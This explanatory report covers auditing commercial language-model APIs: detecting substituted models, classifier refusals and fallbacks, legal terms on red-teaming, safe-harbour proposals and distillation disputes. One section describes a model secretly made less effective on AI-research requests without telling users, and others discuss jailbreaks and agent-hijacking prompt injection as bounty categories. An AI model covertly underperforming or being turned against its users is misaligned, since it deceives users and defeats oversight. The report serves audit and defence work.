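A provider can put a new model behind an old name, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". The software around a model can also change. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Someone testing Claude through that tool could have mistaken a change in the software for a change in the model.

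#### Filters and weaker substitutes

Several Claude models have classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the API reports a successful call, gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and often returns no text. A script that checks only for errors will record the blank reply as the model's answer. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed.

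Anthropic can also pass a blocked request to a weaker model. Its apps do this by default for Fable, sending questions about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology questions to Opus 5. API customers have to turn the feature on, and the reply then names the model that wrote it. After one switch, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour without a new refusal, so testers need to save the model name with every reply.

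How testers count blocked requests can change a score considerably. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, the classifier blocks 100, and Fable solves 80 per cent of the other 900. Counting the blocked tasks as failures gives a score of 72 per cent. If the blocked tasks fall back to a weaker model that solves half of them, the score is 77 per cent. Leaving them out gives 80 per cent. These scores measure different things, so anyone publishing one needs to say how they counted blocked tasks. The access route also matters, because Inspect ignores the fallback setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

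#### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model had a safeguard that testers could not see. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would, without telling the user, make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or using a version with a little extra training.

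After researchers protested, Anthropic announced a reversal within about a day. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly pass to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses.

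Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A random sample of 200 ordinary requests would have had a 6 per cent chance of including at least one affected request. But a test of how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have triggered the safeguard repeatedly and underestimated the model's ability. Without the system card, a tester would have had little reason to suspect that the safeguard had lowered the score.

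#### Resellers that serve something else

Developers block access to their APIs from some countries, and unofficial resellers have emerged to provide it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested 24 endpoints from three services. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

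Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's API, but only about 37 per cent through the three shadow APIs. On safety tests, some endpoints appeared safer than the official model and others nearly twice as harmful. The shadow APIs may have served a different model or been unreliable, but either way a paper that reported their results as Gemini's would be misleading.

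A host can also serve the right model but make it more expensive by lengthening its replies. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden instructions and other methods could make replies more than ten times longer with little loss of accuracy. Its test for this sends each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. If the host has already lengthened the replies, the request adds much less length than usual. Seven of 15 real services showed this pattern.

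### Tests that detect substitution

A test can wrongly flag an honest host that uses a different temperature or adds a harmless system message. A useful test must tolerate such differences and still detect a different model, which many earlier tests could not do. Two recent studies tried an older method, Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of text from two endpoints. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 29 of 30 trials when it allowed for little normal variation. Allowing for more variation stopped these false alarms, but the test then missed a host that used another model for 10 per cent of its replies.

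Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, solve this with obscure factual questions. Models tend to agree on well-known facts and to guess at random about very obscure ones. Between the two are questions that a model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models answer differently. The test has three steps:

1. The tester asks the official API for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions it answers consistently.
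2. The tester asks them again to see how often the official model contradicts itself, and sets a cautious upper limit on that rate.
3. The tester puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and flags it if the disagreements exceed the limit by more than chance would explain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave inconsistent answers to 1.3 per cent of 224 questions, which puts the upper limit at about 4.4 per cent. Answers from one reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed from the official ones 43.8 per cent of the time.

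In controlled trials with 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 substitutions that might save a host money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. One audit cost 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing the questions cost another $7.07 for six models. On six real resale platforms, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven sold Claude. A flag shows that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but not why.

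The test is weaker against a host that swaps only some replies. In simulations, two rounds of questions detected a cheap substitute model 95 per cent of the time only when it produced at least 15 to 34 per cent of the replies, depending on the models. The test also needs answers from the official API, which many customers of shadow APIs cannot access.

*API-TAIL* targets partial substitution in open-weight models, where the tester can run the genuine model for comparison. The tester sends 200 prompts to the host, then uses the genuine model to calculate how surprising each reply is:

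*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) ÷ √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

The surprisal *s*ₜ is the negative log-probability of the token at position *t*. *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model's distribution at that position. A reply from the genuine model should usually score near zero, while one from another model may contain tokens that the genuine model would rarely produce.

Hidden settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the host if the count is higher than almost any configuration used by an honest host would produce. A batch of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and needed two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

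When 10 per cent of replies were swapped, the method caught the host at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged each of 26 honest endpoints no more than 6.9 per cent of the time. But it completely missed one substitute, an earlier release of the same Qwen model running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an earlier method that also needs the weights and checks whether a host's replies rank evenly among the genuine model's. Under *API-TAIL*'s broad assumptions about honest hosts, this earlier test detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions.

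Both new tests cost less than a dollar a run, so a tester can afford to run one before and after a scan. Neither would likely have exposed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because ordinary questions would not have triggered it.

### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Queries show how a system behaves on the prompts tried, which may reveal little about how it behaves on others. It is also hard to study the parts of a system separately using queries alone. If a request for malware fails, for example, the auditor may not know whether the model lacks the skill, was trained to refuse or is behind a filter.

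With access to the weights, an auditor can search for harmful prompts mathematically, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability is missing or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how the company built and tested the system, including its training data and internal results. Land and Bartolo's scan of OLMo is a small example of the advantage of having the weights, because they used the embeddings to identify most of the glitch tokens in advance.

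One reply is that queries are enough to prove that a fault exists. If a model repeatedly turns one product name into another, the fault is real even if no one can explain it. Queries also test the service that customers use, including the filters and hidden instructions that a copy of the weights would leave out. Outsiders can run them without the company's cooperation, whereas the company can choose who gets deeper access.

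Companies also worry that sharing weights could lead to theft. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work without taking a copy, either on the company's premises or by sending their analyses to a secure system that runs them and returns only the results.

Auditors have the strongest case for deeper access when they want to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden trigger or a dangerous skill. Clean replies to a sample of prompts cannot rule out a rare trigger. Access to the weights improves the search but doesn't guarantee success, because nobody can yet use a large model's parameters to identify every prompt on which it will fail.

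## What terms and laws allow an independent auditor to do

A tester's permission to query a model depends mainly on the contract they accepted when opening the account, and partly on the law. The API checks that the key is valid, the account has credit and the traffic is within its limits, and a filter may stop some dangerous requests. Getting a reply therefore doesn't show that the tester had permission. An OpenAI account on the Build tier can send 141,396 short queries in about 28 minutes, even if OpenAI wouldn't approve of them.

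Providers usually split the contract into terms of service, which set the legal conditions of the account, and a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a customer who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action.

### Safety testing

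OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing", which could mean testing OpenAI's own models without an invitation or using them to test someone else's system without the owner's consent. The phrase comes just after the bans on hacking and unlicensed advice and just before the ban on circumventing safeguards. That position doesn't settle the meaning, so a cautious auditor has to assume that the phrase covers both.

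The ban was already in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to it.

OpenAI also tells customers that they may use its models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking". This permission appears among the rules on training rival models and applies only "within these boundaries". It means that people who run benchmarks are not breaking those rules, but it may not override the ban on unsolicited testing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers red-team their own applications. A company with a homework helper built on GPT-6 Luna can therefore test it with hostile prompts on OpenAI's advice, while an auditor who sends the same prompts directly to Luna may be breaking the rules.

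Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deliberately bypassing the guardrails in its products, including by jailbreaking (getting a model to produce harmful output it would normally refuse), "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy has no general ban on evaluation. Under the policy, a blocked request is not in itself a violation, so a tester whose harmless biology questions trigger a filter has not broken the rules merely by being blocked. The exception for security research covers systems that the tester owns or has the owner's permission to test, so it doesn't give outsiders permission to attack Claude.

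Google's December 2024 generative AI policy prohibited bypassing safety filters but reserved the right to make exceptions on grounds such as science and education. Its general terms of May 2024 also banned jailbreaking and adversarial prompting, except within Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. Google decides which tests qualify for either exception.

DeepSeek is the most permissive of the four. Its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) allow API customers to use inputs and outputs for academic research and for training other models. The terms contain no rule on red teaming or safety testing, but they do bind customers to DeepSeek's general rules on user conduct. The version dated 20 January 2025, six days before Willison publicised the scan of V3, gave the same permission (DeepSeek, 2025), so the scan had favourable terms as well as a low price.

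A reseller can set stricter rules than the model's provider. According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, customers need prior approval to red-team any model on its marketplace, because most providers' terms don't support the practice. Someone who red-teams a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter therefore needs a permission that DeepSeek's own API terms don't mention.

A plain vocabulary scan is unlikely to break any of these rules, because asking a model to copy "fortawesome" doesn't bypass a safeguard. But the same project can easily expand to include tests that the rules restrict. For example, an auditor would need Anthropic's authorisation to repeat on Claude the test in which Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens in harmful requests.

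### Automated queries and multiple accounts

APIs are meant for automated use, so sending queries by script is normally allowed, but chat apps have different rules. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar access by bot or script unless the customer uses an API key or has explicit permission. Without that permission, a tester may not run an automated scan through a monthly Claude subscription to save money.

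Rate limits are contractual as well as technical. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from circumventing rate limits, configuring its services to avoid usage limits, and buying, selling or transferring API keys. A tester who spread a scan over five accounts to finish in a fifth of the time would probably break the first two rules. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records that a newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, so testers should check the current wording. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require customers to follow the documentation when using the APIs.

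Anthropic prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection or get around its guardrails, and it prohibits users from returning through another account after a ban. DeepSeek recommends splitting traffic across user IDs, which is different because the IDs belong to one account and DeepSeek can see them all.

### Reverse engineering and training

Most providers restrict tests meant to reveal how a system works inside. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defined reverse engineering to include model extraction (copying a model through its replies) and attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. A scan of an OpenAI model measures behaviour and uses a tokenizer that OpenAI publishes, so there is a good case that it falls outside the definition.

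Rebuilding Claude's secret vocabulary is harder to defend under Anthropic's terms. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* quotes a clause that bars commercial customers from attempting to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". The developer who partly rebuilt the vocabulary used Anthropic's own token-counting endpoint. The clause doesn't define reverse engineering, so whether it covers this work is open to argument.

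OpenAI's November 2026 policies also forbid attempts to bypass safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", the hidden steps its models work through. An auditor who wants to know why a model misread a token therefore isn't allowed to trick it into revealing those steps.

Rules on training can affect an audit even if the auditor trains no model. OpenAI prohibits using its models or their outputs to train substitutes for its products, and the ban covers labels, scores and rankings as well as text. It also covers replies collected during an evaluation if someone later uses or supplies them for such training. Publishing 140,000 raw replies so that others can check a scan differs from supplying them for training, but a notice against that use would make the purpose clear. A tester may use an OpenAI model to grade another model's answers in a benchmark, but may not supply those grades to a rival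 company as a training signal.

The May 2025 agreement made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer didn't distribute them. An auditor could therefore train a small program on OpenAI's outputs to sort replies into copies, errors and refusals. The exception would no longer apply if the auditor released the program, although the ban on training covered only models that competed with OpenAI's products.

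The table shows how these rules probably apply to four activities.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2024–25 terms) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to copy every token | Probably allowed | No specific ban | No specific ban | Allowed as academic research |
| Trying to make it produce harmful output | Barred without an exception | Needs prior authorisation | Barred, with possible exceptions | No specific rule in the API terms |
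| Working out hidden components | Barred | Barred | Barred | No specific rule in the API terms |
| Training a rival model on the replies | Barred | Needs prior authorisation | Barred | Allowed |

### Publishing the results

Under the terms described here, OpenAI and DeepSeek give customers the rights to their outputs and do not require them to submit an audit for approval. The clauses on company names are a less obvious problem for auditors.

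Under the May 2025 agreement, neither OpenAI nor the customer could put the other's name on a website or in the media without written permission. Read literally, that would cover a blog post that names OpenAI as the maker of a faulty model. OpenAI's separate publication policy welcomes research on its API, but the agreement overrode OpenAI's policies where they conflicted. The clause looks like an ordinary ban on implying an endorsement, and researchers routinely name OpenAI's models in papers, but OpenAI could still cite the clause to object to an auditor's published findings.

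DeepSeek bars customers from using its name or trademarks without permission. In April 2026 it added examples of misuse, most of which involve falsely suggesting a partnership or endorsement. It also added penalties that let it end the contract, keep the unspent balance and require the customer to publish a statement that no special relationship exists. An audit report that clearly states its independence is very different from the conduct in those examples.

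### Suspension

All three companies whose current policies are described above can cut off a tester quickly:

- **OpenAI:** Under the May 2025 agreement, the company would make reasonable efforts to warn a customer before suspending access, but could act without notice where necessary. Its current usage policies offer an appeal.
- **Anthropic:** The company can warn, slow, limit, suspend or terminate an account if it suspects a violation. It also disclaims liability for any loss a suspension causes, according to a commercial clause quoted by ConductAtlas.
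- **DeepSeek:** The company can restrict or close an account without notice if it believes the customer may have broken the terms, or if the customer's use threatens the service. It can also announce the action publicly.

An auditor is more likely to have their account suspended than to be sued. Suspension stops the current test and any other research that depends on the account. If the model changes before the company restores access, the auditor may have to start again.

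### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues argued that companies' terms, although meant to deter misuse, also deterred people looking for faults in good faith, and they proposed a remedy. Midjourney had banned the account of one of the 23, the film artist Reid Southen, over his work with Gary Marcus showing that the image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too.

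The paper also describes less visible effects. Some researchers waited to see whether a company punished the first person to try a method. Others chose milder attacks or studied text instead of more provocative images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, so other researchers could not check them and the public learned of problems late. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers might fear losing the chance of a job at the company.

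These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues. The problems are plausible, but the discussions can't show how often researchers abandon a project because of the terms. That would be hard to measure, since abandoned studies leave few traces.

The proposal has two parts:

- **A legal safe harbour:** The company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting vulnerabilities.
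- **A technical safe harbour:** The company protects researchers' accounts from moderation and suspension while they do such work.

An auditor needs protection from both legal claims and account closure. A company that has agreed not to sue could still end the test by closing the auditor's account. If only the account is protected, the auditor could finish the test and then face a claim for publishing the results.

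More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the idea when the paper appeared. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research.

#### Would misusers claim to be researchers?

The main difficulty for providers is telling researchers from people who intend harm. Both may send a model thousands of requests for dangerous instructions, and anyone can write "academic study" on a form. If providers exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, people who intend harm could evade the bans by making the same claim.

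Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise researchers' accounts, which would also stop it from favouring friendly researchers. Or it could enforce its rules as usual but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The legal promise would cover only people who had followed the agreed rules, so a false claim of good faith would not be enough to gain protection.

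Vetting in advance works best for people with an institution behind them, and could exclude a capable hobbyist with $20 of API credit. An appeal is open to anyone, but the test stops while the company considers it, and an appeal can't undo the harm if someone has already obtained a working recipe for a weapon. The case for vetting in advance is strong for tests that dangerous, but an appeal would usually be enough for a vocabulary scan or a check for political bias.

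#### Why researcher programmes are not enough

Companies already have programmes for outside researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part and can favour people who share its values. They report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants, while others might never receive a reply or a reason for rejection. They also say there is too little money and staff to handle applications.

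Social media platforms have used their terms to restrict access to public posts, and some researchers received legal threats. AI companies have even more control over access, because people normally need an account to use a leading model and its replies aren't visible to anyone else. An outsider who loses access can't keep studying the model by reading its replies to other people.

A programme can still provide things that a safe harbour can't, such as free credits, a version of the model without filters or help from the company's engineers. An auditor may well want both, but only the safe harbour would protect a project that the company had no interest in supporting.

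### What companies have adopted since

Almost a year after the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still contain no general safe harbour for safety research, but both companies give permission case by case or through particular programmes.

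The most concrete progress has come from HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting faults. In January 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement of authorisation and legal protection for people who test AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The company already had one for security research, but many AI faults are not security holes. According to CyberScoop, the new statement also covers AI safety and the study of unintended behaviour.

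The statement doesn't automatically cover every AI model. HackerOne explains that a safe harbour works because an organisation declares certain research authorised and protects it from legal action by that organisation. A tester must therefore check whether the company has adopted the statement, and for which systems. Even with this legal protection, an automated abuse system could still close the tester's account.

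### Official ways to get permission

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. The program accepts reports of harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade its account restrictions (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers text that hijacks another user's agent, for example to make it leak private data. The attack must work at least half the time. A tester who sees 15 successes in 20 independent attempts can be about 95 per cent confident that the attack meets that standard.

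Most glitch tokens would not qualify, because a misspelt product name isn't dangerous, but a token that reliably made an agent send private files to a stranger could qualify. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public programme, but invites researchers to apply for occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. OpenAI may also reward other faults that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

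A bounty program pays for selected findings, not for a full audit. It is unlikely to pay for a report of no failures in 30,000 trials, although such a result can be valuable to the public. Bounty rules also commonly restrict what participants may publish before the company has dealt with a fault, so an auditor should read them before submitting anything.

Anthropic offers a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose legitimate work triggers its filters. Successful applicants get access with adjusted safeguards, which could help an auditor find out whether the model lacks a skill or a filter is blocking it. But the auditor would then be testing a different system from the one ordinary customers use, and would need to report that. Auditors accepted into either program would still need separate permission from Anthropic to jailbreak its models.

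OpenAI can also grant partners exceptions to its usage policies. It considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and limits each exception to that partner and use. Its published example concerns national security. An independent auditor can ask for an exception but has no right to one.

Research credits reduce the cost of testing but do not suspend the usage policy, so a recipient still needs permission for restricted tests. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of API credit, and Anthropic gave credits for work on AI safety and alignment. At the prices given earlier, $1,000 would pay for 12 scans of GPT-6.2 Astra without reasoning, but not for even one scan with 200 reasoning tokens per reply.

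OpenRouter has one of the clearest procedures for getting approval to test models. An applicant emails a description of the research, the models and providers to test, the techniques and the expected timetable. OpenRouter usually takes five business days to decide, and it can refuse the request. It also coordinates with providers so that they don't flag the account.

Government institutes have the deepest access of any outside testers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has done similar work. These arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation, and the institutes negotiate what they can publish. A private auditor can't apply for the same access, but may be able to work for an institute as a contractor.

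### US computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms could count as exceeding authorised access, which would have let a company use its terms to decide what was a crime.

Two court decisions have greatly reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination, although the sites' terms forbade false information. A federal district court in Washington held that merely breaking such terms would not violate the Act, though its decision doesn't bind other courts.

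In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work, so he had not exceeded his authorised access.

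A tester with a valid API key is in a similar position to Van Buren. The company has given the tester access to the model, and using it for a forbidden purpose doesn't by itself make that access unauthorised. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether a contract can too. A company could argue that its terms never authorised a safety tester to access the model at all.

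A tester's legal risk rises after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. A tester who opens a new account after a suspension therefore has a much weaker defence than one who unknowingly broke a usage policy.

Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. Its definition, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, covers work done solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", and in a way designed to avoid harm. Searching for a token that hijacks an agent fits this definition well, but it is less clear that measuring political bias does. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

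A company can sue for breach of contract even if the tester has broken no computer-crime law. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, each side's total liability was normally limited to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The limit didn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that knowingly running a forbidden test was wilful, so a tester shouldn't count on it. The agreement sent most disputes to private arbitration but allowed OpenAI to ask a court to stop unauthorised use.

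### US copyright law

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent such measures to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

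The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. The Office concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have helped, because a company could still close a researcher's account.

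The refusal to grant an exemption left researchers without the legal certainty they wanted, but it didn't make AI research illegal. Sending ordinary prompts with a valid key is also quite different from breaking a digital lock. The risk is greater for someone who bypasses an access control to reach a hidden model or its software. An existing exemption protects some good-faith security research, but it may not cover a study of bias. Exemptions run in three-year cycles, so the next set is due in October 2027.

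### The European code of practice

European rules come closer to giving some evaluators a right of access. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but DeepSeek was not among the original signatories.

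Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This access includes the models' reasoning, where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may provide it through an API or on their own premises, and must publish their criteria for judging applications. They don't have to provide it for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

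The code also contains a form of safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

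This closely resembles what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it covers fewer people and subjects. The company still selects the evaluators, and the tests must concern systemic risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can copy Cebuano words would be unlikely to qualify. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which gives signatories a stronger reason to keep their promises.

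### Checks to make before a scan

1. **List every contract that applies.** A tester who uses a reseller needs to check its rules as well as the developer's. One who downloads an open-weight model avoids the API terms, but must follow the model's licence and the terms of any company that rents out the hardware.
2. **Save dated copies of the terms.** OpenAI's usage policies changed on 20 November 2026, and DeepSeek's amended terms can take effect seven days after publication. A long test may start under one version and finish under another.
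3. **Separate ordinary prompts from attacks.** Copying tokens and answering benchmark questions are usually low-risk. Jailbreaks, attempts to reveal hidden reasoning and requests for dangerous information need a closer look, and often permission.
4. **Look for an existing programme.** Check that it covers the exact model and type of fault, and whether it protects the account as well as promising not to sue. Read its publication rules before accepting credits or special access.
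5. **Ask for permission in writing where the terms require it.** The request should name the models, methods, number of queries and dates, and state that the tester intends to publish. No reply does not mean yes.
6. **Use one properly registered account.** Do not borrow keys or add accounts to get round a rate limit. If the limit is too low, ask the provider to raise it.
7. **Decide what to do with the replies.** Check whether the terms restrict training on them, and attach any necessary conditions before sharing the data.
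8. **Get legal advice for the risky cases.** These include tests that need a false identity, defeat an access control or collect personal data. The tester's own country may have stricter laws than the United States.
9. **Save results as they arrive, and stop if the provider says so.** Local copies preserve the finished part of a scan if the account closes. Appeal a suspension through the official route, and do not resume from another account.

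## Why providers restrict access, and what that costs auditors

Auditors want cheap bulk access to models, but so do rival developers, who can use it to collect training data, and criminals, who can use it to write scam messages or search software for weaknesses. In 2026 AI companies and the US government tightened access to prevent such uses. Auditors face the same restrictions, and some of their traffic looks much like the traffic that providers want to stop.

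### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

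A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a developer can pay for an expensive query once, keep a good answer and reuse it. The student model doesn't gain all of the teacher's abilities, but it can learn selected skills and costs less to run.

Distillation is legal and common. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic and OpenAI object to rivals training on their models' outputs without permission, and both companies' terms restrict it.

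### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 more fraudulent accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The table compares Anthropic's figures with the January 2025 scan of DeepSeek-V3, which took 141,396 calls.

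| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Size relative to the V3 scan |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About the same |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 24 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 92 times |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 205 times |

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers (Taipei Times, 2026). Mahmood said in written testimony to the committee that Google and xAI had accused Chinese companies too. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that distillation let foreign companies release products that seem to match American ones on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported.

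The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the most detailed government accusation on 8 September. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said that DeepSeek had used it to train V3 and R1.

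China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as standard. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

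In papers that Reuters reviewed, Chinese researchers described training models on the outputs of American models. How much this contributed to China's leading commercial models is less certain. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

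Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's counts come from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In their advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek collected data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model came out until the second half of 2025. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may have named the right models but the wrong period.

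### Why an audit can look like distillation

Anthropic lists three typical signs of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content valuable for training. A vocabulary scan has the first two, since it sends the same instruction many thousands of times and changes only the token. It lacks the third, because a list of copied tokens is almost useless as training data.

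Other audits are harder to tell apart from misuse. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against criteria, write out the reasoning behind an answer, and produce versions of politically sensitive replies that would satisfy censors. An auditor may also use a model as a grader, ask it to explain a mistake, or send it politically sensitive questions to test for bias. The provider often can't judge the purpose from one prompt, so it has to consider the account's whole pattern of use.

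Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers' accounts and 4,995 others, so about 85 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. Auditors would probably be overrepresented among those customers because, unlike most customers, they send many similar prompts.

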